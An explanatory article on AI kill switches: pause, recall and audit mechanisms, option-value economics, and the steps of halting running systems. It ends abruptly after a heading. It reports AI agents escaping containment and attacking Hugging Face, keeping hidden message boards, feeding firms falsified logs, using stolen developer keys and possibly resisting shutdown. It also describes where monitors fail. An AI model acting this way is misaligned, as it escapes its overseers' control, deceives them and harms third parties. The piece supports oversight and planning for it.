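# Building the ability to pause, recall or audit AI into its infrastructure before it is needed

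## What it means to build in a power to intervene and leave it unused

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a latent option is an ability to intervene that someone builds and tests before it is needed, then leaves unused until a person with authority invokes it. It might pause an AI system, recall a released model from its users, or let an inspector check what a company ran last month. Most public discussion uses the term "kill switch". That discussion grew quickly in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the incident.

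Suppose a company runs a data centre with thousands of AI chips and rents them out. Before it opened, the company's engineers installed a command that halts every job in the building and tested it in an empty hall. Nobody has used it since. Customers train models and serve answers to the public there just as they would in a similar data centre without the command. The two data centres differ only in what their operators could do in the future, and much of the argument about latent options is about whether that difference burdens anyone now.

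OpenAI has built something close to this command for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring software sends the identifier of a suspect job to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission, finds the job marked as terminated and rejects the request. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores permissions already granted. Stopping a single job this way may well become routine, but the power to stop all of them at once could go unused for years.

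### The layers where someone can step in

An AI system has no single off switch. A question typed into a chatbot passes through layers of equipment and software that different parties control. The user signs in with an account, or a program presents an API key, a digital password that lets one piece of software call another. The request then crosses the network to the model-serving software, which loads the model's weights and divides the work among machines. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. The developer often rents the machines through an account with a cloud company. They sit in a data centre, and their chips do the arithmetic. Engineers call the whole process inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, as opposed to training it.

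Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the possibilities with three terms. An intervention level is a place in the stack where someone can act. An intervention owner is whoever has technical control there and can carry out a shutdown order; this need not be the company that developed the model. An intervention action is what the owner does, and every level offers both surgical and blunt actions. Applied to the layers above, the scheme looks roughly like this:

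| Level | Likely owner | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The developer, or a business that resells the model | Suspend one user or one key | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Model-serving software | Whoever hosts the weights | End one session | Stop all inference from the model |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Revoke one credential | Close the customer's account |
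| Network | Carriers, internet exchanges, the site's own staff | Block one address for a time | Cut every route to a site |
| Data centre | The site's operator; the power utility from outside | Halt one job | Shut down the building |
| Chip | The machine's owner; the chip maker, if it has kept a way in | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of one type |

Controls can be most specific close to the user. Axios reported that Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The US government also worked at this level in June 2026, when it tried to slow down OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by asking the company to stagger the release, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Software controls have a weakness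 because the model is software too. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* therefore places the switch in a separate control system, outside the model's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot ignore or disable it.

Actions lower in the stack are blunter but depend less on software working as intended. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls for data centres: kill switches on chips, limits on the interconnect (the links that let chips work together), and outside measurements that reveal what kind of job is running. Interconnect limits fall between narrow and broad because they would hurt training most. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while many inference jobs fit on a few.

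None of these levels is sufficient alone. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the available measures in six escalating steps, from monitoring to cutting grid power, and gives a reason each might fail. An agent may hold credentials that no human knows about, so revoking the known ones would leave it running. Copies of the model may already be on machines that the developer does not control. To cut a site off the network, officials would have to reach many private firms, and missing one path could leave the site connected. Cutting grid power may not shut a site down either. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

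The difficulty of cutting off an AI system depends heavily on how far it has spread. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. He considers doing the same worldwide almost impossible.

### Pause, recall and audit

People use "kill switch" for at least three different interventions, and each needs different things in place beforehand.

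A pause stops or slows AI training or operation in a way that someone can later reverse. It needs a stop command that reaches every relevant job, saved state, and a restart that works. For a training run, the saved state consists of checkpoints, which are stored copies of the half-trained weights. OpenAI described an outage in which the restart caused the damage. A protective circuit breaker had worked as intended, pausing some of the scheduling that assigns machines to models. Automated systems kept queuing changes during the pause, using out-of-date information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and knocked several inference engines out of service together. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

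A recall withdraws a model, or one of its capabilities, from people who already have access. If the developer serves the model from its own machines, it mainly needs a way to cut users off and an older version for them to fall back on. If the weights are on other people's machines, the developer needs some lasting control over those copies. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Such a developer could have an excellent pause command for its own data centres and still be unable to recall the licensed model.

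An audit uses trustworthy records to check what someone trained, ran or changed, but it doesn't stop any of it. It is also the power that most needs to be built in early. A company can add a stop command to equipment or software already in use at any time before the emergency, but it can't go back and record past activity. The records must also be out of the AI system's reach. In the scenario just described, the agent gives the firm falsified logs for weeks, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Tamper-evident records, which may not prevent interference but are built so that it leaves a detectable trace, would at least have shown that something had altered them.

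### Capability, duty, authority and use

The technical ability to stop a model, a law that obliges a company to have that ability, a power to order the company to use it, and an actual shutdown are four different things. People often conflate them in public debate. For example, Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) describes a proposed mandate for companies to maintain a capability to shut down services "at the behest of the government", and in the next sentence calls all of this "such authority".

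The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, separates the ability to intervene from the power to order an intervention. One subsection would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference, end user access and shut a model down. This is a capability duty, a legal duty to be able to do something without a duty to do it now. Another subsection would create an order power, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take such steps after determining that a serious incident has occurred. Congress could pass either without the other. The politicians behind the bill want both, and a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW lists them separately: AI systems that have kill switches, and clear federal authority.

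A government can get an AI model shut down without a kill-switch law. Two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The text of Lieu's bill is dated 13 July, after that shutdown. A company can always turn off a model it hosts, and a government with enough leverage can make it do so, so the absence of a kill-switch law is poor evidence that no one can shut a model down. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its deployer's control. They fault current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

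Separating the four also shows which one an objection is about. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Who and when are questions about the order power. What it would shut off is mostly a question about the capability, and engineers can make progress on it while lawyers argue about the rest. Vermeer's main worry, in Hall's article, is about use. Shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, so a company with a working switch may not want to use it.

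Deciding to halt a system can also take far longer than halting it. OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is legitimate, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). The decision may therefore take about fifty times as long as Control Room's 35-second halt.

### Three conditions and four hard cases

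An ability to intervene counts as a latent option if it is installed, has been shown to work, and changes nothing for users while it is idle.

Tests can show only to some degree that an unused power to intervene works. In the imagined data centre, the test on an empty hall proves that the command reaches the machines, but not that customers' jobs would restart cleanly. Detection is harder to prove than stopping, and a switch is little use if nobody knows when to press it. Axios reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring in ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. These results are hardly reassuring, but they are useful to have in advance.

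A chip licence that expires unless someone renews it is hard to classify as a used or unused power. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that must receive a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related "operating license" for AI chips in 2024. Engineers can install and test such a mechanism, and users notice nothing as long as the renewals arrive. But the mechanism is never really idle, because it stops a chip whenever a renewal fails to arrive, even if nobody has decided to intervene. A broken server at the licensing office could therefore stop every chip that depends on it.

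A good reason to accept that risk is that an adversary can block a stop signal, whereas blocking a licence renewal only makes the chip stop sooner. Control Room involves the same trade-off, since requests fail by default if the system breaks down or someone tampers with it. Whether the power counts as unused then depends a lot on the length of the licence. A chip with a one-year licence that renews automatically comes close to a latent option. If the licence lasts one minute, the chip's owner needs the issuer's continuing consent all day, and the issuer's power is hard to call unused.

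An audit needs a log that has already been recording, so only the power to inspect the log can be left unused, and the recording itself takes resources now. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its research models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A plain log should need much less, because no model has to read it as it grows, but once the records exist, a court, a thief or a curious employee may read them. It probably makes sense to judge recording as a current practice, by its present expense and privacy risks, and to treat only the power to open and check the records as the latent option.

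A shutdown plan that exists only on paper is neither installed nor proven to work. In its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) notes, and the promise does not show how quickly a halt would happen or whether it would hold. Written plans still matter, and Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone issuing an order may have to know: where the incident comes from, what action would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. Finding the right engineer at a network carrier could use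 up the hours that a fast switch was supposed to save. A plan becomes part of a latent option once a working switch exists and the staff have rehearsed with it.

Nobody outside the maker's circle can say whether a secret backdoor works, who holds the key, or whether somebody has already used it. The backdoor still seems to meet the definition, because its maker has installed it and perhaps tested it, and users notice nothing. So "shown to work" has to mean shown to people other than the builder, including some of those who would bear the consequences, and "a person with authority" has to mean someone whose authority others can check. A backdoor cannot meet either requirement while it stays hidden. An outsider who discovers it may also be able to use it, and the people who depend on the system would have had no reason to guard against that.

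## Option value as a reason to build early

A company that installs a halt command or a tamper-evident log pays for it now and may never need it. The usual justification is option value, a concept from the economics of irreversible decisions. Option value is the extra value of keeping later choices open when decision-makers expect to learn more. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for forests and wild land, and engineers later used it to design car parks and bridges. Advocates of AI off-switches now make a similar argument, although some of its premises hold less well for AI than for a car park.

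### Waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain quantities as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace uncertain future benefits with their averages and compare those. Henry proved that this leads planners to make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

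Suppose a government can build on a tract of wild land now, or leave it and decide again in ten years. Buildings will be worth 10 in the later period whatever happens. The wild land has a one-in-four chance of being worth 30, if researchers find a valuable plant there, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its average later worth is 7.5, so a planner who compares averages expects to build eventually and values the later period at 10. But a government that leaves the land alone can wait for the research. A quarter of the time it keeps the land wild and gets 30, and otherwise it builds and gets 10, for an average of 15. The chance to learn before deciding is therefore worth 5.

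Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general version. If D is the later benefit of developing the land, P is the later benefit of preserving it, and E[ ] means the average over possible futures, then:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The left-hand term is the average value of choosing the better use once the future is known, and the right-hand term is the value of choosing the use with the higher average beforehand. The difference, which is the option value, is never negative, and it is positive only if some new information would change the decision. The paper's partly hypothetical example concerns a mountain habitat in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The expected later benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the government should wait unless the immediate benefits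 of development exceed those of preservation by more than that.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) examined how this quantity relates to the ordinary value of information. Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information because it is what learning is worth to someone who has not yet built. A government that has already cleared the land gains nothing from discovering the plant. Similarly, a warning about AI is worth little to people who cannot act on it.

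An off-switch can have a positive option value and still not be worth building. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the economist A. Myrick Freeman for confusing the option value of preservation, which is never negative, with its net benefit, which can be. Quasi-option value was Arrow and Fisher's name for the concept, to distinguish it from an older one based on risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which a planner then weighs against costs as usual. Advocates of an off-switch therefore have to show that keeping the choice open is worth more than it costs.

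Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same logic to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out their simplest model, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory now or a year from now. Say the factory costs 1,000 and would earn 100 this year. From next year it will earn either 140 or 60 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 100 on average after subtracting the cost. If the firm waits, it builds only in the good case, where the factory is worth 540 after the cost. Waiting is therefore worth half of 540, discounted by a year, or about 245. That is about 145 more than building now, which is the value of the option to postpone. Fisher shows that this option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent.

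The factory example is a little awkward for advocates of early building, because a halt mechanism is also an investment that can't be fully recovered, so the theory can support waiting to build it. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses the theory to argue for delaying AI laws, since regulators can keep their authority in reserve until they know more. That argument is partly compatible with building early, because authority in reserve is valuable only if regulators can use it later, and using it may require equipment built in advance. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify building early. Advocates also need a reason to think that building late would be much worse.

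### Paying for stronger columns

The owner of a standing forest has the option to preserve it for free, but in engineering someone usually has to buy the option. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) defines a real option as a "right, but not an obligation" to take some later course of action, and prices one for a multi-level car park.

A parking garage is forecast to need space for 750 cars on opening day and 750 more over the next decade, but actual demand could be 50% above or below that. Each level holds 200 cars. If the forecast were certain, the best design would have six levels and a net worth of $6.24 million. Across 2,000 scenarios with uncertain demand, the average worth of that design falls to $2.87 million, because a fixed building loses money when demand is low and can't expand when demand is high.

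Their flexible design starts with four levels, on columns and footings strong enough to carry more. The stronger structure adds 5%, or about $0.7 million, to the initial construction cost. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. This design is worth $5.12 million on average, and the worst loss falls from $24.68 million to $12.62 million. A smaller building is already the better choice under uncertainty, but the best fixed design, which has five levels, is worth only $2.94 million, so most of the improvement comes from the ability to expand.

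The Tagus bridge in Lisbon is a real example on a larger scale. According to de Neufville and colleagues, the Portuguese government initially spent considerably more on steel, construction and access so that the bridge could one day carry a second deck for trains. Many years later, designers added the railway and connected it efficiently to an urban rail system planned in the meantime. The original builders had to allow for the weight of trains without needing to know the route. Power plants built so that carbon capture can be added later follow similar reasoning.

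According to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, an expandable garage needs thicker columns, bigger foundations, and a prefabricated building system that allows expansion with little closure. Strengthening the foundations under a finished garage would be far harder, so in this case retrofitting is worse than building early. The garage is also an easier case than AI in other ways. The owner who pays for the columns collects the later profit, whereas a chip buyer who pays for a shutdown mechanism would be protecting mostly other people. The garage owner also gets a clearer signal of when to act, such as two years of full parking levels. Finally, a shutdown mechanism could be used to attack the chip's owner, while spare strength in a column poses no such risk to the owner of the building.

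### The argument for AI

To carry the argument over to AI, its advocates need five premises:

- Serious harm from AI is possible but uncertain.
- People will learn more about the danger before it is too late to act.
- A mechanism added after a warning would work less well than one already in place.
- The mechanism costs little while it is idle.
- Whoever controls it will use it when it is needed, and won't misuse it.

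One of the most direct arguments for building early comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance defines an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down unsafe AI systems and projects. It would also let governments verify that dangerous development wasn't continuing elsewhere. MIRI argues that work should begin now because building this infrastructure could take years. Countries could start without first agreeing on a halt, on the grounds that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wanted to.

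Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made this case to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 26 November 2025. He said in his opening statement that Canada could keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and drug-discovery tools, and that only the race to AIs that exceed humans in every way had to stop (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2025). When committee member Luc Thériault then asked about the off-switch, Bourgon replied that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist, but that "we need to be able to build in the capability" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He admitted that "branding is hard", because people hear "off-switch" and imagine someone turning off all AI development.

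His fellow witness, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, was more sceptical about acting early. He told the committee that passing laws faster does not make them better, and that heavy duties can hurt small and medium-sized businesses without protecting the public. His warning was about AI legislation in general, not off-switches, but it is relevant to the assumption that the mechanism is cheap to maintain. A capability duty that required every small firm to write impact assessments would be expensive even if no government ever used the order power.

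MIRI also departs from the option argument. It expects that humanity would probably use the off switch for a long halt, and it recommends the switch as a start if a halt is not yet politically feasible. It adds that nobody can guarantee a warning before a catastrophe. If a warning is unlikely, there is less reason to leave the switch unused. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. MIRI's position is consistent because it thinks the existing evidence already justifies a halt. Someone who accepts only the option argument could support building the switch and still oppose using it now.

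In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reach a similar conclusion about preparation from a much more optimistic view of technology. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building expertise, gaining access to information and acquiring flexible legal powers. They think governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would repay the money. Their proposals mainly concern institutions, so they cover the people who would decide on a shutdown more than the equipment that would carry it out, although both take years to prepare.

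### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise:

value of building early = s·p·(e1 − e0)·L − K − q·M

Here p is the chance of serious harm, L is the loss if it happens, and s is the chance of a timely warning. People who receive a warning avoid a share e1 of the loss if the mechanism is already in place, but only e0 if they have to retrofit it. K is the cost of building and holding the mechanism, q is the chance that someone misuses it, and M is the loss from misuse.

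Take s = 1, p = 0.05, L = 1,000, e1 = 0.6, e0 = 0.1, K = 10, q = 0.02 and M = 500. These numbers are purely illustrative. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. The mechanism costs 10, expected misuse costs another 10, and the value is 5. Early building is worthwhile here, but not by much. If one input changes while the others stay as they are, the value reaches zero at these points:

| Input | In the example | Value reaches zero at |
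|---|---|---|
| Chance of a timely warning (s) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of serious harm (p) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Loss if harm occurs (L) | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share avoided with early building (e1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share avoided with retrofit (e0) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of building and holding (K) | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of misuse (q) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Loss from misuse (M) | 500 | 750 |

An especially small change in q, one extra percentage point of misuse risk, wipes out the benefit, and it's hard to imagine anyone estimating that risk so precisely. Safeguards against misuse may therefore matter as much as the engineering of the switch. Small errors in estimating the gain also compound, because its inputs are multiplied together. If s, p and L are each 10% lower than in the example, the gain falls from 25 to about 18 and no longer covers the costs.

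Someone who agrees with Winter and Bullock about the stakes could argue that L should be vastly larger. With L at 10,000, the gain would be 250, which would make the construction cost of 10 unimportant. Misuse would still matter, though. M may have to rise along with L, because a power that could stop AI across a whole economy might also do enormous damage in the wrong hands.

### Does delay make retrofit impossible?

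The formula's result depends heavily on the gap between e1 and e0. For chips, the argument for a large gap is that every month of delay adds hardware without the mechanism to the world's stock, and nobody can put new circuits into a finished chip. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told the same Canadian committee that AI chips already have security features that could support a hardware shutdown, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen phone, according to openparliament.ca. Some retrofits might therefore need only software. The calculation below assumes the harder case, in which only new chips can carry the mechanism.

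*Data Insights*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months. That was down from roughly six times in 2023. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the total capacity ever sold will double at about the same pace. In 18 months the total would be about four times as large, and today's chips would make up a quarter of it. Epoch AI's estimate that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year gives almost the same result.

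This calculation does not account for chip retirements, which would shrink the share of old chips further. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database also leaves them out, but Epoch AI judges their effect on the total to be small. A slowdown in sales would matter more. If sales stayed flat at today's level for 18 months, today's chips would still make up about two-fifths of the total.

Rapid growth therefore weakens the claim that delay is fatal. A government that missed the chance to require a mechanism this year could require it in 18 months, and 18 months after that about three-quarters of the world's computing power would have it. But the delay would leave more chips without the mechanism. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026. An 18-month delay from then would raise the number without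 the mechanism from 15 million to about 60 million. These older chips would soon be a minor problem if the danger comes from whoever has the most computing power, because their share of the total would shrink, but even 15 million would be far too many if an escaped agent could do serious damage with a few thousand.

The growth rate also shows how much warning a retrofit would need. Suppose every chip sold after a warning carries the mechanism, and the share of loss avoided is proportional to the share of computing power covered. In the worked example, early building stops being worthwhile when e0 reaches 0.2, a third of the 0.6 that full coverage achieves. New sales would take about five months to cover a third of the stock, so waiting would be better if there were more warning than that. A retrofit would achieve almost nothing with only a few weeks of warning.

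This overstates the case for retrofitting, because a new chip mechanism would take the years of preparation that MIRI describes and could not be ready on the day of the warning. It seems sensible for engineers to finish and test a mechanism now, which would cost much less than putting it in every chip, and for governments to decide later whether to require it. If they did, growing chip sales would raise the share of chips with the mechanism faster.

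MIRI is concerned about the supply chain as well as the installed base. It considers controls on chips promising because the supply chain is brittle, and expects them to become much less promising if it expands. Today a government might have to persuade only a handful of firms. If many more firms and countries learn to make advanced chips, sales of chips without any such mechanism could keep growing. We can't tell from Epoch AI's doubling time how likely that is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points to a related difficulty, since a mechanism installed only at the leading developers would miss most of the world's AI computing power.

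### When learning favours less flexibility

In the early models, the decision-maker could only develop the whole tract or none of it. A government choosing an off-switch would face questions of degree, such as how many chips to cover and how strong to make the lock. When the choice is continuous, the prospect of learning more does not always favour keeping more flexibility. Hanemann noted that some of his conclusions need modification in this case, and a 1980 theorem by the economist Larry Epstein gives a sufficient condition for determining the direction of the effect.

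Information can sometimes replace a reserve. A family that will know its medical bills before it has to pay them may need less in savings than one that won't. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The preference holds when information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

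That last condition is a helpful test for AI. In the worked example, a warning is more useful to people who have a switch than to people who must improvise, so better warnings strengthen the case for building one. But if researchers found a reliable way to correct a dangerous model's behaviour, they would need the switch less. The case for building early is therefore strongest for people who expect to learn that a system is dangerous well before they learn how to fix it.

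Freeman also argued, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted, that some information comes only from going ahead with development. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Much of what people know about AI risk likewise comes from building and testing models, so a pause would give up some learning. A latent option to pause avoids this loss while it stays unused, because development continues. The same reasoning supports building at least a small version of the switch, since people can't find out from a design alone whether it works. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right amount of development depends on how quickly more of it stops yielding information. For the switch, a trial in a few data centres might yield most of the information.

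### Building the wrong thing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that change is slow and expensive. Winter and Bullock write about the related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law can adapt.

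A latent option only partly resolves the dilemma. It makes late control easier, and Collingridge himself favoured choices that would be easy to correct later, but its builders still have to guess early what kind of control people will need. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Engineers could make the same mistake in hardware. For example, a limit on the links between chips might do little about an agent that runs on only a few chips.

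The best reply is probably to build general abilities now and leave the specific rules for later. A command that halts any job, or a log that records every change of weights, should stay useful in more futures than a lock designed for one type of model. The Lisbon bridge succeeded in this way. But a command that can halt any job can also halt the wrong ones. A more general mechanism may raise both e1 and q·M.

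### Commitment and the effect of having a brake

An option that is valuable to its holder can impose costs on others. Pindyck (1991), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that irreversible investments are especially sensitive to risk. A government that wants more investment may therefore gain more from stability and credibility than from tax incentives or lower interest rates. A data centre is an irreversible investment. Suppose it earns a steady income, which its owner discounts at 10% a year. If the owner also sees a 1% annual chance that the government will shut it down permanently without compensation, its value falls by about 9%, even if the shutdown never happens. That loss should be counted in K, and it could easily exceed the cost of the shutdown equipment.

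A short, reversible pause with compensation would reduce the value far less. Investors also can't assume they are safe just because no formal power exists, since the US government brought about the June 2026 shutdown without one. A narrow power with published conditions might leave them less uncertain than an improvised one, but a vague power would make them more uncertain.

Some advocates of a halt would object that an option commits nobody to using it. Someone will still have to invoke it, probably under commercial pressure not to. The formula assumes that the holder always acts on a good warning. If the holder acts only some of the time, the gain shrinks in proportion, and in the worked example early building loses its value once the chance of action falls below 80%. A rule agreed in advance that requires a pause when a test crosses a threshold would make action more likely, but it would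 give up some of the flexibility that made the option attractive.

The moral-hazard objection is that people take more risk when they believe something will limit the damage. A developer with an off-switch might release a model earlier, or give its agents more freedom, than it would without one. In the worked example, the expected loss without early building is 45, because a retrofit avoids a tenth of 50. With early building, the expected loss is 20, and construction and misuse bring the total to 40. The two totals would be equal if the switch encouraged enough extra risk to raise the chance of serious harm from 5% to 6.25%, and above that level having the switch would be worse than not having it.

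It's hard to say how likely that is. Some extra speed would bring benefits that the formula leaves out. A developer that knew its switch failed in 40% of cases would also have more reason to stay careful than one that thought it always worked, so publishing failed tests could reduce the moral hazard. Liability could help too, since a developer that had to pay for harm would bear some of the extra risk it took. Bullock (2026) considers liability rules with insurance requirements and punitive damages compatible with the strategy of keeping options open.

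## Stopping AI systems that are running

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have been offline. The model was trying to answer a question, and it reached the chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

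### The steps of a halt

To halt an AI system, people have to detect a problem, decide to act, show that the order is genuine, stop the jobs, confirm that they have stopped, and save enough to restart them later. In September OpenAI detected a problem fairly quickly but then lost hours on the remaining steps.

Detection can also be the slowest step by far. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about. At the time, the company was closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads". According to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), Anthropic found three escapes from test environments by reviewing more than 141,000 past records of cybersecurity evaluations, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

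OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that works in stages, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute, which check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity.

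OpenAI's rules give staff 30 minutes to check an alert about a critical security boundary. If they haven't shown by then that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, the run went on for about five times as long as the rule allows.

Bigger decisions involve more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process seems reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but it's probably too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking someone. Agreeing on halting conditions in advance can save time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists such conditions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as something developers' policies share.

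A competitor or vandal could also use a stop command to do damage, so the system has to authenticate the order, meaning check that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Engineers usually do this with digital signatures, and they can require two people to sign. The more an order would stop, the stricter the check should be. Halting one research job by mistake wastes a little time, and OpenAI lets its monitoring software pause a job directly if the risk looks serious enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A slower check is justified for an order to halt all of the company's systems, because a mistake would seriously harm its customers.

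Most of the tools for stopping jobs already exist because operators need them for other reasons. A job scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines, routinely makes jobs wait or give up their machines to other jobs. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, describes a scheduler that gives projects time budgets and uses time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same chips. Operators can use the same software to carry out a halt order by suspending jobs and keeping new ones from starting.

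Operators can also revoke credentials, the keys and passwords that let an agent use other systems. This is useful when the main concern is the agent's access to those systems. But a company can revoke only the credentials it controls. OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents had used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and only the issuer of those keys could cancel them.

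Operators of a public AI service can stop requests from reaching a suspect model by changing the traffic routing, the software that sends each user's request to a machine. They can redirect the requests to an older model, which users may barely notice, or return an error message. Either way, the suspect model's machines fall idle without anyone having to switch them off.

A message that the job has ended is not enough to confirm the halt. Programs that an agent started earlier may keep running on other machines after the model has stopped producing output, so operators need to look for those too. A capable system might also resist being shut down, which is a reason to keep both the controls and the evidence of a halt out of its reach. Measuring network traffic or chip activity can provide a second check.

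The last step is saving the state. If a training run stores a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average. On 10,000 chips, that is 5,000 chip-hours, or less than a thousandth of a month-long run. Stopping a training run therefore loses little work, and most of the cost comes from the chips sitting idle afterwards. Investigators also need the saved state. OpenAI will not restart the run that escaped in September and plans a new one with more alignment measures, so any checkpoints from the old run are useful mainly as evidence.

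### What the 35 seconds cover

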